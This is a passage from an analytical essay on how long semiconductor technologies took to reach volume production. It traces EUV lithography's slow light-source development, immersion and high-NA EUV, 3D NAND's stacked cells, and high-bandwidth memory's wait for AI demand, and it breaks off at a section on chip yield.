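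Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. An ordinary polished surface reflects almost none of this light head-on. EUV mirrors therefore have 40 or more pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. Each pair is about half a wavelength thick, so the weak reflections from successive pairs leave in step and reinforce one another. The mask is a mirror of the same kind with a light-absorbing pattern on top. The scanner projects a reduced image of this pattern onto the wafer's light-sensitive film, the resist.

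*Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) describes a light source in which a nozzle shoots tin droplets 20 to 30 micrometers wide through a vacuum chamber, about 50,000 of them per second. A first laser pulse spreads each droplet into a wider, thinner target. A second, much stronger pulse turns the target into a plasma that emits EUV light, and a curved collector mirror focuses this light through a small opening into the scanner.

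Very little of the laser's energy reaches the wafer in an EUV scanner. About 5 percent of it becomes EUV light, and some of that light never reaches the scanner, so a source that delivers 200 watts to the scanner needs a laser of more than 20 kilowatts. Each mirror then loses about a third of the light that reaches it, so about 2 percent remains after ten reflections. After further losses, about half a watt of the 200 reaches the wafer. That is enough to expose roughly 100 wafers per hour, while a 193 nm scanner exposes 200 per hour with a 90-watt source.

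### From a doubted image to a consortium

Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT came to EUV lithography from a different method, in which a mask sits just above the wafer and x-rays cast its shadow. The masks proved too hard to make. Kinoshita (2005) recalls in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography* that colleagues studying superconducting films had meanwhile made a multilayer of tungsten and carbon. He set out to use such coatings for mirrors that would project a reduced image. He printed his first lines in 1985 and reported them at a Japanese physics meeting in the autumn of 1986. He writes that the audience treated the result as "a big fish story".

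*EUV Lithography*, a later review, gives the image's resolution as 4 micrometers, coarser than what factories were then printing with ordinary light. The image still counts as the first demonstration because Kinoshita had published a working system that printed a pattern with multilayer mirrors. One argument for a later date is that his mask was a stencil that let the light through. He showed a reflective mask in 1989, with lines of half a micrometer, and Bits&Chips' *The prehistory of EUV* treats that year as the real start. Counting from 1989 would shorten the lag by three years.

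In the United States, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed a similar system with a wavelength of 4.48 nm in 1988, and a group at AT&T experimented at around 36 nm. Within about two years, both groups moved to 13 or 14 nm, where molybdenum and silicon make good mirrors. In 1990 the AT&T group printed 50 nm features, far smaller than any factory then needed.

After that result, the physics was hardly in dispute, but the mirrors were not accurate enough for a practical scanner, which needed aspherical surfaces accurate to 0.5 nanometers or better. Around 1990, opticians could shape them to within about 8 nanometers. In 1993, Tinsley, an American optics company that had worked on the Hubble telescope's corrective optics, delivered mirrors accurate to 1.5 and 1.8 nanometers. Its engineers told Kinoshita that they could make whatever they could measure. Gary Sommargren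 at Livermore improved the measurements by comparing the light reflected from a mirror with the nearly perfect spherical wave that emerges from the end of a glass fiber. With better measurements of this kind, accuracy reached 0.3 nanometers by 2000.

The US Department of Energy began funding EUV research in 1993, at three national laboratories working with AT&T. A consortium of chip companies called EUV LLC, which Intel helped manage, followed in 1996 or 1997. Kinoshita judged that the consortium had brought EUV close to practical use by the time it ended in November 2002. If a committed industrial program began in 1997, development took about two decades. That is an early start date to choose, because the consortium could not build production machines itself and, according to Kinoshita, no maker of lithography machines took part.

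ASML, the Dutch company that is now the only supplier of EUV scanners, shipped two "alpha" machines in 2006, one to imec and one to a research center in Albany, New York. The prototype reportedly took 23 hours to process a single wafer.

### Waiting for light

Kinoshita wrote in 2005 that the light source was the critical issue. Sources delivered about 10 watts, but a machine would need 115 watts to expose 100 wafers per hour. In 2011, the first machines at chipmakers were still at 10 watts. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2011 figure, from Fomenkov and colleagues, many of them at ASML's light-source subsidiary Cymer, includes only power that stays stable enough for exposing wafers over at least an hour. Even so, there seems to have been little progress toward a production source in those six years.

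The 2011 machines were ASML's NXE:3100 scanners, which chipmakers used to develop their processes. According to WikiChip, they processed up to 10 wafers per hour. At that speed, EUV could not compete even where one EUV exposure replaced four older ones. The single exposure took at least six minutes per wafer, while a 193 nm scanner running at 200 wafers per hour can make four exposures in 72 seconds.

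The next model, the NXE:3300B, first shipped in 2013. The throughput of ASML's EUV machines rose from 9 wafers per hour in early 2014 to 140 in February 2018, according to *Productivity gains*, an ASML chart published by optics.org. The decisive step came in the summer of 2017, when ASML demonstrated a 250-watt source and, according to New Electronics' *Power source problem solved for EUV*, reached 125 wafers per hour on the NXE:3400B, its first production model.

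| Date | Machine | Source power (watts) | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2005 | Experimental sources | about 10 | – |
| 2011 | NXE:3100 at chipmakers | 10 | up to 10 |
| 2013 | NXE:3100, development version | 50 | – |
| 2014 and after | NXE:3300B at chipmakers | 40, later 80 to 100 | 9, later up to 50 |
| Late 2015 or early 2016 | NXE:3300B, development version | 210 | – |
| 2017 | NXE:3400B | 250 | 125 |
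| February 2018 | NXE:3400B | – | 140 |

The power target also rose, from 115 watts in 2005 to more than 200 by the time Fomenkov and colleagues wrote, for the same 100 wafers per hour. Much of the increase probably came from the resist. Throughput depends on power divided by dose, the energy that each square centimeter of resist needs. Kinoshita had hoped for a resist so sensitive that 30 watts would be enough, but he also noted that sensitive resists tended to produce rougher lines. One reason is that an EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so the same dose contains far fewer photons, and their random arrival makes the edges ragged. A higher dose smooths the edges but slows the machine. WikiChip's throughput figures are based on a dose of 10 millijoules per square centimeter for the NXE:3100 and 15 for the NXE:3300B, while Fomenkov and colleagues use 20.

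The source became stronger mainly because engineers learned to convert more of the laser's energy into EUV light. In the 2011 design, the tin droplet served as one of the laser's mirrors, so the laser fired by itself when a droplet arrived. The timing was simple and reliable, but engineers could not control the shape of the pulse, and only 0.8 percent of the laser energy that hit the tin became EUV light. The 2013 development version used a separate laser to start each pulse and added an earlier pulse to spread the droplet. Laser power on the droplet rose by half, from 8 to 12 kilowatts, while the conversion efficiency tripled to 2.5 percent. Further work on the laser and the shape of the target raised the efficiency above 5 percent in 2015.

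More power also sent more tin toward the collector mirror. Engineers filled the chamber with thin hydrogen gas, which slows the fast tin ions and combines with tin on the mirror to form a gas that pumps can remove. By 2017 some collectors had lasted more than 100 billion pulses, which takes about 560 hours of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses per second. An early target for the most critical parts of the source was 30,000 hours. Chipmakers started production soon afterward, probably without collectors that met this target.

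Mask defects were another obstacle. A bump or pit a few nanometers high beneath the mirror layers can disturb the reflected light and print a flaw on every chip, and cleaning can't remove it because it is buried under 40 pairs of layers. Defect densities are hard to compare across so many years because inspection tools found ever smaller defects, and a density means little without the smallest defect size counted. Kinoshita still listed masks and resist among the unsolved problems in 2005, so a strong light source alone might not have been enough for production by the end of that decade.

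The light source delayed EUV the longest. Bits&Chips' *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power* calls it by far the main reason that EUV missed its planned introduction around 2010. The order of events supports this. An AT&T group had printed 50-nanometer features in 1990, and the mirrors were accurate enough by about 2000, but the source didn't reach 250 watts until 2017. Chipmakers were satisfied with the machines' productivity in 2018, although they accepted machines that were available only about 90 percent of the time, less than they were used to.

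### Promised dates and actual dates

Samsung first adopted EUV for its 7 nm process in 2018, according to DIGITIMES. *TSMC, Samsung, Intel 'đặt cược' tương lai vào một cỗ máy*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha, dates the first use by both TSMC and Samsung to 2019. The dates probably differ because chips usually go on sale some time after a process starts, and the first smartphone with an EUV-made chip went on sale in 2019. *EUV Lithography* also dates the start of high-volume production to 2019, which is the better end date here. The lag from laboratory to production is then 33 years, and the development lag, counted from 1997, is 22. Using Samsung's 2018 start would shorten both by a year.

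| Forecast or target | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Paolo Gargini of Intel, recalling the 1994 roadmap | "something decent" around 2010 | Process-development machines in late 2010, volume production in 2019 |
| Industry roadmap current in 2005 | 32 nm chips in 2009 | First volume production in 2019, at 7 nm |
| Cymer's goal in the early 2010s | 250 watts "next year" | Demonstrated in 2017 |

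Gargini's comment, which Semiconductor Digest reported, was too vague to clearly count as a failed forecast. A machine on which chipmakers could develop processes arrived in late 2010, but if he meant volume production, he was nine years too early.

The 2005 roadmap was less accurate, even though far more information was available. It expected production in four years, but production took 14. Trial production of 32 nm chips was supposed to finish within about two years, by 2007, although the light source had less than a tenth of the required power. A reader of Kinoshita's article could have seen this gap, and nothing in the article suggests how it would be closed in time.

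Forecasts did not improve much when the remaining problem was the power of the light source. Martin van den Brink, then ASML's chief technology officer, admitted in 2011 that the source was not a great story and probably would not be for a while. At a 2017 conference, Michael Lercel of ASML joked that when he worked at Cymer in the early 2010s, the 250-watt goal "was always next year" (*ASML Claims Major EUV Milestone*). When the NXE:3300B scanner was new, ASML was still presenting EUV as the way to make the 10 nm node, but manufacturers made that node with 193 nm light.

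### Immersion lithography

Chipmakers could wait for EUV because they had found a much easier way to print smaller features with 193 nm light. Immersion lithography puts a thin layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. The numerical aperture (NA) is n × sin θ, where n is the refractive index of the material in that gap and θ is the largest angle from the perpendicular at which light reaches the wafer. In air, n is about 1, and the best lenses had an NA of 0.93. Water has an n of 1.44 at this wavelength, so the same angle gives an NA of about 1.34. This shrinks the half-pitch by about 30 percent with the same light source.

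Researchers described immersion lithography in the 1980s, but few needed it while shorter wavelengths were still on the way. By about 2002 the next wavelength, 157 nm, was in difficulty because it required large calcium fluoride lenses, which are hard to make without flaws. Interest in immersion revived because 193 nm light has a wavelength of 193 / 1.44, or 134 nm, in water, so it could print finer patterns than 157 nm light in air. Factories were using immersion in production about five years later.

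Immersion lithography, which puts water between the last lens and the wafer, created a limited set of new problems. Bubbles in the water could scatter the light, droplets left on the wafer could cause defects, and the water could wash chemicals out of the resist. Engineers could study these problems on existing scanners by modifying the last lens and adding a water supply, while the lasers, the masks and most of the machine stayed the same. With EUV, they could not measure the throughput of a production machine until someone had built a strong enough light source.

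Immersion lithography's five years are closest to a development time, so they should be compared with EUV's 22 years, not its 33. If the count starts with the 1980s work, immersion also took around two decades, but for most of that time nobody was trying to bring it into a factory.

Immersion also made it harder for EUV to compete, because an EUV scanner had to be fast enough to beat an established method that kept improving. Fomenkov and colleagues credit chipmakers with "tremendous progress" on 193 nm scanners through double and quadruple patterning, which build one fine pattern from several exposures or extra processing steps.

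### High-NA EUV as a test

ASML's newest EUV machines raise the numerical aperture (NA) from 0.33 to 0.55. At a k₁ of 0.32, this reduces the half-pitch from 13 to about 8 nm. These high-NA machines use the same wavelength, tin-plasma source and basic mask design as the existing ones, so they are a reasonable test of whether a successor to an established tool reaches volume manufacturing faster than the original did.

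High-NA EUV scanners have new optics and new moving stages. The mirrors shrink the mask's pattern by different amounts in the two directions, which halves the area the scanner can expose at once, to 26 by 16.5 millimeters (429 square millimeters). A larger chip needs two exposures that meet exactly at the seam. More Than Moore's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* puts the price of one system at close to $380 million, two to three times that of an ordinary EUV scanner.

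Intel finished installing the first commercial high-NA EUV system at its research site in Oregon in April 2024. The first volume product followed a little over two years later, in July 2026, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel was using high-NA scanners for certain layers of some Panther Lake laptop processors, with yields matching those of ordinary EUV, and was shipping the chips to customers. Ordinary EUV took about six years to reach that stage after the first NXE:3300B in 2013, and more than eight after the first NXE:3100.

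The development lag for high-NA EUV is harder to establish. Fomenkov and colleagues reproduce a throughput model from a talk van den Brink gave in October 2015, and it already has a separate curve for a high-NA machine with new stages. The high-NA program was therefore at least being planned 11 years before the first product. That is half of EUV's 22 years, but more than twice as long as immersion took.

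The July 2026 date for high-NA EUV only narrowly meets the definition of high-volume manufacturing. Intel designed its 18A process for ordinary EUV and has qualified the relevant layers on both types of machine, so it could make the same processors without high-NA. More Than Moore suspects that the volume will vary with how much machine time research leaves free. ASML (2026) reported in September that Intel had processed more than a million wafers with high-NA, but that count includes machine testing and research, so it gives little indication of how many chips Intel has sold.

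Earlier forecasts were mostly for a more demanding milestone. Intel had promised "product proof points" on 18A in 2025, with production use to follow on its next process, 14A. In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected high-volume manufacturing in 2027 and 2028. *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) linked production use to Intel's risk production of 14A in 2027. The July announcement came before both dates, but it involved a product that does not need the new machine. DIGITIMES reports that volume production of 14A is planned to start in 2028, and More Than Moore reports that high-NA will be optional for outside customers even on that process.

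Cost is now a bigger obstacle for high-NA EUV than getting the machine to work. SemiAnalysis, drawing on IBM's work, estimated that one high-NA exposure costs about two and a half times as much as an ordinary EUV exposure, according to More Than Moore. At that ratio, a high-NA exposure saves money only when it replaces three or more ordinary ones. On this estimate, most layers would not reach that point until around 2030. Supporters reply that every exposure saved also removes a mask, an alignment step and a chance of defects, which may make high-NA worthwhile for some layers. Intel's matched yields show that the machine can do the work, but not that it does so more cheaply.

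Ordinary EUV scanners are improving alongside the newer high-NA models, much as immersion lithography improved while chipmakers waited for EUV. ASML's NXE:3800E, an ordinary EUV scanner, exposes 220 wafers per hour, according to a conference abstract by Hummler, compared with about 175 for the current high-NA model. Fouquet expects ordinary EUV machines to reach at least 330 around the start of the next decade, according to remarks reproduced in Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*. Part of the reason is a more powerful light source, the component that once held EUV back, which ASML has now demonstrated at 1,000 watts.

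Industry-wide use of high-NA EUV is still years away. In September 2026, ten systems were operating at four customers and three more were being shipped or installed, according to Huang's (2026) *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*. ASML expects to build about 65 ordinary EUV scanners in 2026 alone, according to DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor*. Engadget's *Samsung and TSMC hope AMSL's new machines will help* reports that Samsung plans to use high-NA for memory chips by 2028 and TSMC for advanced processes from 2030. A larger mask, which would remove the need to join two half-size exposures, should be ready for production by 2033 under a plan that ASML (2026) announced with TSMC.

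## How long did 3D NAND and high-bandwidth memory take?

3D NAND, which stacks flash memory cells on top of one another, went from a published test array in 2007 to a product in 2013. Stacking let flash makers do without the EUV scanners that logic manufacturers were waiting for to print finer patterns. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks whole memory chips, took a similar time to develop and first appeared in a graphics card in 2015, but it did not have a large market until years later.

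### Why flat flash memory stopped shrinking

Flash memory keeps its data when the power is off. Each cell is a transistor with an extra layer that can hold electrons between the gate and the channel. Stored electrons counteract the gate's voltage, so the transistor needs a higher voltage to turn on. To read a cell, the chip applies an intermediate voltage and checks whether current flows. A cell that can hold several distinguishable amounts of charge stores two or three bits instead of one. NAND flash connects many cells in series to form a string, which saves wiring.

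In the original version, the strings lie flat on the wafer, and manufacturers added capacity by making the cells smaller. According to *3D NAND* (Jones, 2016), Samsung went from 120 nm in 2003 to 16 nm in 2014, with a new generation almost every year. By the end, the critical layers needed quadruple patterning, and patterning was nearly two thirds of the cost of processing a wafer.

Smaller cells also stored data less reliably. The charge in one cell shifted the voltage at which its neighbors turned on, and each cell held so few electrons that losing or gaining a handful mattered. In a doctoral thesis, Miccoli (2013) noted that even a single electron stuck in the insulating oxide could disturb a cell's turn-on voltage. The consultant Mark Webb (2014), in *[Gu]estimating the NAND Future*, estimated that the step to 15 or 16 nm cut the cost per bit by about 20 percent, compared with 40 percent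 for earlier steps. He thought smaller flat cells were physically possible but would not repay the investment.

### One hole through the whole stack

Stacking cells does not automatically make them cheap. Two papers in 2006 described flat NAND arrays built one above another, but each added layer needed its own fine lithography. Suppose a chip has n layers, C₁ is the cost of the parts that all layers share, C₂ is the cost of each layer, and y is the share of chips that survive the making of one layer. Then, leaving out any extra chip area,

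cost per bit is proportional to (C₁ + n × C₂) / (n × yⁿ)

More layers spread the shared cost over more bits, but each layer adds its own cost and lowers the yield. If 95 percent of chips survive each layer, only 44 percent survive sixteen. Simple stacking also requires a separate set of driver transistors for every layer. *Bit Cost Scalable Technology with Punch and Plug Process* (Tanaka, Kido and colleagues, 2007) estimated that these effects would stop the cost per bit from falling after about three layers.

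The Toshiba team's alternative was to pattern the whole stack at once. The factory first deposits the gates as continuous plates, with insulator between them. It then etches holes down through all the plates, coats the walls with a film that stores charge, and fills the holes with silicon. Each place where a silicon column passes through a plate is a memory cell, and the column is a vertical string of cells. Kioxia, the successor to Toshiba's memory business, still explains the process this way in Kioxia's *What is the 3D Flash Memory “BiCS FLASH™”?*

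The chip also needs an electrical contact to every plate, so the factory cuts the edge of the stack into a staircase. It covers the stack with a thick resist, etches one stair, shrinks the resist a little and etches again. One lithography step can therefore produce several stairs.

In Toshiba's design, a cell takes up 6F²/n of chip area, where F is the half-pitch and n is the number of layers. With a half-pitch of 40 nm and 32 layers, this is 6 × 40² / 32, or 300 square nanometers. A flat cell takes up about 4F², which is 1,024 square nanometers at a half-pitch of 16 nm. Flat memory would need a half-pitch of about 9 nm to match the stacked cell's area.

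In 3D NAND, the length of each transistor's gate equals the thickness of a deposited plate, so it no longer depends on lithography. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017) gives feature sizes of 15 to 19 nm for the last flat chips and 30 to 50 nm for 3D NAND. At the larger size, interference between cells was no longer a major problem. Jones estimated that patterning accounted for less than a third of the processing cost of Samsung's 32-layer chip. The difficult steps were now depositing dozens of uniform films and etching millions of deep, narrow holes through them.

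### From Toshiba's test array to Samsung's product

Tanaka and colleagues made 90 nm test arrays with 512 kilobits per layer. In separate tests of the vertical memory transistors, the threshold voltage shifted by less than half a volt after 10,000 write and erase cycles. They also projected that the programmed and erased states would still be 2.5 volts apart after ten years. In the announcement reproduced in *Toshiba Develops New NAND Flash Technology* (2007), Toshiba acknowledged that it still had to bring reliability up to the level of existing chips.

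The 2007 array counts as the first demonstration because manufacturers went on to produce 3D NAND the same way, by etching and filling holes through a whole stack. If any stack of NAND cells counted, the first demonstration would be in the 2006 papers, and the time to volume manufacturing would be a year longer.

By 2009 Toshiba had a version with 16 layers, and Samsung had published several designs of its own. *Architecture and Process Integration Overview of 3D NAND Flash Technologies* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) cites one from 2008 and three from 2009. In *Multi-Layered Vertical Gate NAND Flash Overcoming Stacking Limit for Terabit Density Storage* (2009), Kim, Choi and colleagues presented a design in which the gates stood upright and the strings stayed horizontal.

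Samsung chose a different design for production, which Jang, Kim and colleagues had presented in *Vertical Cell Array using TCAT(Terabit Cell Array Transistor) Technology* (2009). It keeps Toshiba's vertical strings but replaces the silicon gates with metal ones. The factory builds the stack from silicon oxide and silicon nitride, etches the holes and fills them with the channel material. It then cuts slots through the stack, etches out the nitride through them, and deposits the charge-storing films and metal gates in the gaps. The nitride is a temporary layer, like the temporary gate Intel had used to make its high-k transistors in 2007. Samsung took about four years to get from this paper to a product.

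On 6 August 2013, Samsung (2013) announced that it was mass-producing the first 3D NAND, a 24-layer, 128-gigabit chip. The lag from laboratory to production is therefore six years. Jones dates the chip to 2014, which would make the lag seven years. In August 2015, Webb (2015) wrote in *3D NAND Cost and Transition Timeline* that Samsung had been earning revenue from 3D NAND for more than a year, which fits either date.

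### How long until it paid?

Samsung published no yields, but Webb's estimates give reason to doubt that its first 3D chips made money. In August 2014 he estimated that Samsung's 32-layer chip cost 2.32 times as much per bit as flat 16 nm memory with two bits per cell. One reason was that Samsung's cells were about four times as large as he had expected from the number of layers and the feature size. At about 1,200 square nanometers instead of 300, each cell was slightly larger than a flat 16 nm cell, so most of the benefit of stacking was lost.

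Jones's figures for the amount of data per area show how quickly this changed.

| Chip | Bits per cell | Gigabits per square millimeter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flat, 16 nm | 3 | 1.1 |
| Samsung, 24 layers | 2 | 0.97 |
| Samsung, 32 layers | 3 | 1.86 |
| Samsung, 48 layers | 3 | 2.62 |

Samsung's first 3D chip was less dense than the best flat memory, partly because it stored only two bits per cell. With three bits per cell and 32 layers, Samsung claimed to get more than twice as much memory from a wafer as with its flat chips. But a 3D wafer cost about 70 percent more, by Webb's estimate, and fewer of its chips worked. He thought yields were below 50 percent in initial production and came close to those of flat memory after more than a year.

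Adding further layers was cheap by comparison. Webb estimated that going from 32 to 48 layers increased the number of cells by 50 percent and the wafer cost by 5 to 10 percent. At the same yield, this would lower the cost per bit by 27 to 30 percent.

Sources disagree about when 3D NAND became cheaper than flat memory. Webb (2017), in *3D NAND Status and Roadmap*, concluded that flat memory was cheaper until mid-2016, when it lost its advantage to chips with 48 layers. Jones thought that Micron's 32-layer chip was already 25 percent cheaper per bit. Micron's chief financial officer gave a similar figure of 20 to 25 percent in December 2016 (Shilov, 2016, *Micron 3D NAND Update*). Siva Sivaram, a Western Digital executive, said in EE Times' *64 Layers is 3D NAND's Sweet Spot* that the company first considered 3D NAND truly competitive on cost at 64 layers.

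They may all have been right about the chips they knew best. Micron and its partner Intel put part of the control circuitry underneath the memory cells. Jones credited this design with a 22 percent density advantage over Samsung at 32 layers. Micron's 3D chip held three times as much data as its flat chip in about the same area, so it could cost more than twice as much to make and still be cheaper per bit. The cost advantage arrived in 2016 or 2017, about three or four years after Samsung's announcement.

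3D NAND could still have been profitable earlier, because customers may pay more for a better drive. A shortage that began in June 2016 also helped profitability. According to Webb, manufacturers reported price increases of 15 to 30 percent while their 3D costs were falling. If Samsung's claim is accurate, 2013 is a reasonable date for the first volume product. If volume manufacturing requires mature yields, the date is late 2014 or 2015, and the lag is seven or eight years.

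### When 3D overtook flat memory

Other manufacturers were slower. Intel and Micron announced that they were moving 3D NAND into production, but in IEEE Spectrum's *Intel and Micron Move 3-D NAND Into Production*, analyst Jim Handy advised readers to be somewhat skeptical of the promised delivery dates. Micron started high-volume production in early 2016, and by that December more than half of the bits it made were in 3D chips.

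Across the industry, 3D NAND passed half of total flash bit output in 2017. TrendForce's *3D-NAND to Account for Over 50% of Total NAND Flash Bit Output* (2017), published in April, forecast this for the third quarter. In August, Webb estimated that 3D NAND would make up about half of all bits for the full year. Both figures predate the end of the year, but they agree well, and Samsung and Micron had already passed the halfway mark. 3D NAND took six years to get from the laboratory to a first product and another four to become the main kind of flash memory.

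Toshiba, which had invented the process, was among the later companies to convert. It had little reason to hurry because its old technology was harder to improve on. Its flat 15 nm chip held 128 gigabits in 139 square millimeters, while Micron's 16 nm chip took 173 square millimeters to hold the same amount. Converting a factory was also disruptive because, according to Shilov, the additional deposition and etching machines required two to four times as much floor space for the same number of wafers.

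Webb predicted the cost of 3D NAND well but underestimated how quickly its volume would grow. In 2015 he expected it to take the lead in cost in late 2016, which was about right, but he expected its share of bits to stay below 50 percent until at least 2018. Manufacturers converted faster than that once 3D chips were cheaper. His most optimistic forecast was for a technology without a comparable product. In 2014 he wrote that dense resistive memory, which stores data as a change in a material's electrical resistance, could begin to replace NAND as early as 2017, but it did not.

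### Why six years was enough

Researchers at Toshiba, a memory manufacturer, expected the cost of flat memory to start rising soon and chose a structure to avoid this. 3D NAND's lag was short partly because it was first built when a replacement for flat memory would soon be needed. The first hafnium dioxide transistor and the first gate-all-around transistor were built without such a deadline, which accounts for much of the difference in their lags.

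3D NAND also used techniques and equipment that factories already had. Storing charge in silicon nitride was an established technique, and the patterns were coarse enough for existing scanners. Engineers did have to develop better etching, but they could add layers gradually. Samsung began with 24, and Webb expected the industry's 64-layer chips to ship in high volume from 2017. A flash chip repeats the same cell billions of times, whereas a new logic transistor has to work in many different circuits. Spare cells can replace defective ones, which is one reason Webb did not expect every added layer to lower yield automatically.

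A single etch could reach only a limited depth. Er-Xuan Ping of Applied Materials, which makes factory equipment, said in 2016 that existing tools could not etch holes through roughly 60 or 70 layers. Manufacturers therefore built and etched the stack in two parts and joined the strings of memory cells. They had to align the holes precisely, and Webb thought the method could add about 10 percent to the cost, but it let them keep using the same kind of cell.

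### Memory beside the processor

High-bandwidth memory is designed to supply data to processors faster. A processor usually keeps its working data in DRAM, which is faster than NAND but loses its contents without power. Ordinary DRAM chips sit on a circuit board some distance from the processor, with room for only a limited number of wires between them, so a fast processor can spend much of its time waiting for data.

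HBM stacks several DRAM dies (single chips without their packages) on top of a base die that handles communication. Thousands of through-silicon vias (TSVs) connect them. To make a TSV, the factory etches a narrow hole into the silicon, lines it with insulator and fills it with copper. It then grinds the back of the wafer until the copper is exposed, so each die can pass signals to the one above.

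The finished stack could sit directly on the processor, but the processor would then need TSVs too. As the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *TSV Stacked DRAM (Hynix, Micron)* explains, the alternative is to place both side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon with very fine wiring. AI processors with HBM use this arrangement, so their production depends on advanced packaging capacity as well as on chip factories.

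The interposer has room for 1,024 data connections per stack. Bandwidth, the amount of data that moves per second, follows from a simple formula:

bandwidth in gigabytes per second = connections × gigabits per second per connection / 8

The first generation of high-bandwidth memory had 1,024 connections, each running at 1 gigabit per second, for a total of 128 gigabytes per second. Because the connections were short and slow, they used little power per bit.

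### From through-silicon vias to the first graphics card

The idea of connecting chips through the silicon is much older than HBM. Patents described it in the 1960s, and a group at Tohoku University in Japan presented a three-layer memory chip with vertical connections in 2000. Companies became interested in the mid-2000s. According to the South Korean memory manufacturer SK hynix, most held back because the technique needed a lot of new equipment and might not succeed.

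The graphics chip designer AMD and SK hynix (called Hynix until 2012) developed HBM together. KitGuru dates the start of the work to 2006 or 2007, while SK hynix dates its own product development to 2009. Both dates can be right if AMD first looked for a replacement for existing graphics memory and SK hynix committed later. Daum's *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix* says the project took eight and a half years, which also puts the start at about the end of 2006, counting back from 2015.

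Neither company could easily finance the project. Raja Koduri, who later headed AMD's graphics division, said that the team had "boiled soup with stones". Hynix was losing money again in late 2011, and AMD had four chief executives during the project.

The industry body JEDEC adopted the HBM standard in October 2013, and SK hynix introduced the first chip in December. That month an executive said mass production would start in the second half of 2014, according to CDRinfo's *SK hynix To Work With On TSV Chips* (2013). AMD's first graphics cards with HBM went on sale in 2015.

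The lag again depends on the starting point:

| Starting point | Years to the first product in 2015 |
|---|---:|
| Three-layer memory at Tohoku University, 2000 | 15 |
| Start of AMD's work, 2006 or 2007 | 8–9 |
| SK hynix's product development, 2009 | 6 |
| First HBM chip, 2013 | 2 |

For high-bandwidth memory, the laboratory-to-production lag is 15 years if the principle is stacking memory chips and connecting them through the silicon. The development lag is six years for SK hynix, or eight to nine if AMD's early work counts as a committed program, which is doubtful. The two years from chip to graphics card cover a much later stage, since by 2013 the chip had a standard, a manufacturer and a customer.

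A standard does seem to have mattered. Micron promoted a rival stack, the Hybrid Memory Cube, and Daum says a key reason it lost to HBM was that it failed to become a standard. Both products used TSVs, their hardest manufacturing technology, so a working TSV process was evidently not enough to create a market.

### Waiting for AI

Data centers adopted HBM early. Nvidia used the second generation in its P100 processor in 2016, one year after AMD's graphics card came out. But sales remained small, because HBM was expensive and few programs needed so much bandwidth.

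Myeong-jae Park, the head of HBM design at SK hynix, recalled that customers in the 2010s considered HBM's speed and capacity unnecessary. The company was also struggling to develop HBM2, and colleagues openly described his department as "somewhere off the beaten path". SK hynix tells this history as a story of perseverance, so it has a reason to exaggerate the early difficulties. But companies rarely invent internal doubts about a product they are now proud of, and SK hynix acknowledges elsewhere that the first HBM did not get an explosive response.

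SK hynix describes 2020 as the turning point, when AI and scientific computing began to create demand for HBM2E. Large language models are unusually well suited to HBM because they have to read most of their parameters from memory to produce each new piece of text. If those parameters take up 100 gigabytes, reading them once takes about 0.2 seconds at 512 gigabytes per second, the speed of the four HBM stacks on AMD's 2015 card. With faster memory, the same processor can generate text faster, or serve more users if it handles their requests together.

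Each generation also became faster, and the stacks grew taller.

| Generation | Volume use from | DRAM dies per stack | Bandwidth per stack (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HBM | 2015 | 4 | 128 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 4 or 8 | 256 |
| HBM2E | 2020 | 8 | 460 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 8, later 12 | 819 |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 8, later 12 | about 1,200 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 12 | 2,000 or more |

A single HBM4 stack therefore has about four times the bandwidth of AMD's entire 2015 card. Until HBM4, nearly all the increase came from faster signals over the same 1,024 connections. HBM4 doubles the number of connections to 2,048. According to 3DTested's *SK hynix completes development of HBM4*, SK hynix's version runs at 10 gigabits per second per connection, 25 percent above the standard, which gives 2,560 gigabytes per second by the formula above.

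Taller stacks are harder to cool, and the thinner dies inside them warp more easily. Starting with HBM2E, SK hynix injected a liquid between the dies and hardened it, instead of placing a film between them. This method removes heat better and made volume production easier. Along with growing demand, it helps explain why HBM2E was a turning point for SK hynix in particular.

By then, new generations moved into production quickly. SK hynix began mass-producing HBM3 seven months after developing it, according to its *First Movers on a Path That No-one Has Taken Before* (2022). HBM3E also took seven months, from its announcement in August 2023 to mass production in March 2024. These intervals would be a poor guide to how long a new kind of memory takes, because they exclude most of the design work and because customers were now helping with development from an early stage.

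The financial effect came later still. SK hynix reported that HBM accounted for more than 40 percent of its DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2024, nine years after the first graphics card with HBM. In 2025 the company had revenue of 97 trillion won (about $72 billion) and an operating profit of 47 trillion won, but these totals include ordinary DRAM and flash memory.

HBM took about six years of committed development to reach a first product. Demand picked up five years later, in 2020, and about four years after that HBM became a main source of revenue for its leading manufacturer. Better manufacturing and faster generations helped between the first product and 2020, but the wait was mostly for customers who could use the bandwidth.

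## What takes the time between a working device and a working production line?

HBM makers waited years for customers, and nobody needed a hafnium gate or a gate-all-around transistor until decades after the first ones worked. But even after companies committed to a technology, they took years to manufacture it: about four for Intel's FinFET, six for SK hynix's HBM and 22 for the industry's EUV program. During that time, engineers had to raise the yield, fit new steps into an existing process, prove that the chips last, and line up suppliers and chip-design software. More money can shorten some of this work considerably but has little effect on other parts.

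### Yield

A dust particle, a scratch or a patterning flaw can ruin a chip. If such defects land on the wafer at random, their number per chip follows a Poisson distribution, and the share of chips with no defect is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield, A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A large AI processor covers about 8 square centimeters, which is close to the most that a scanner can expose at once.

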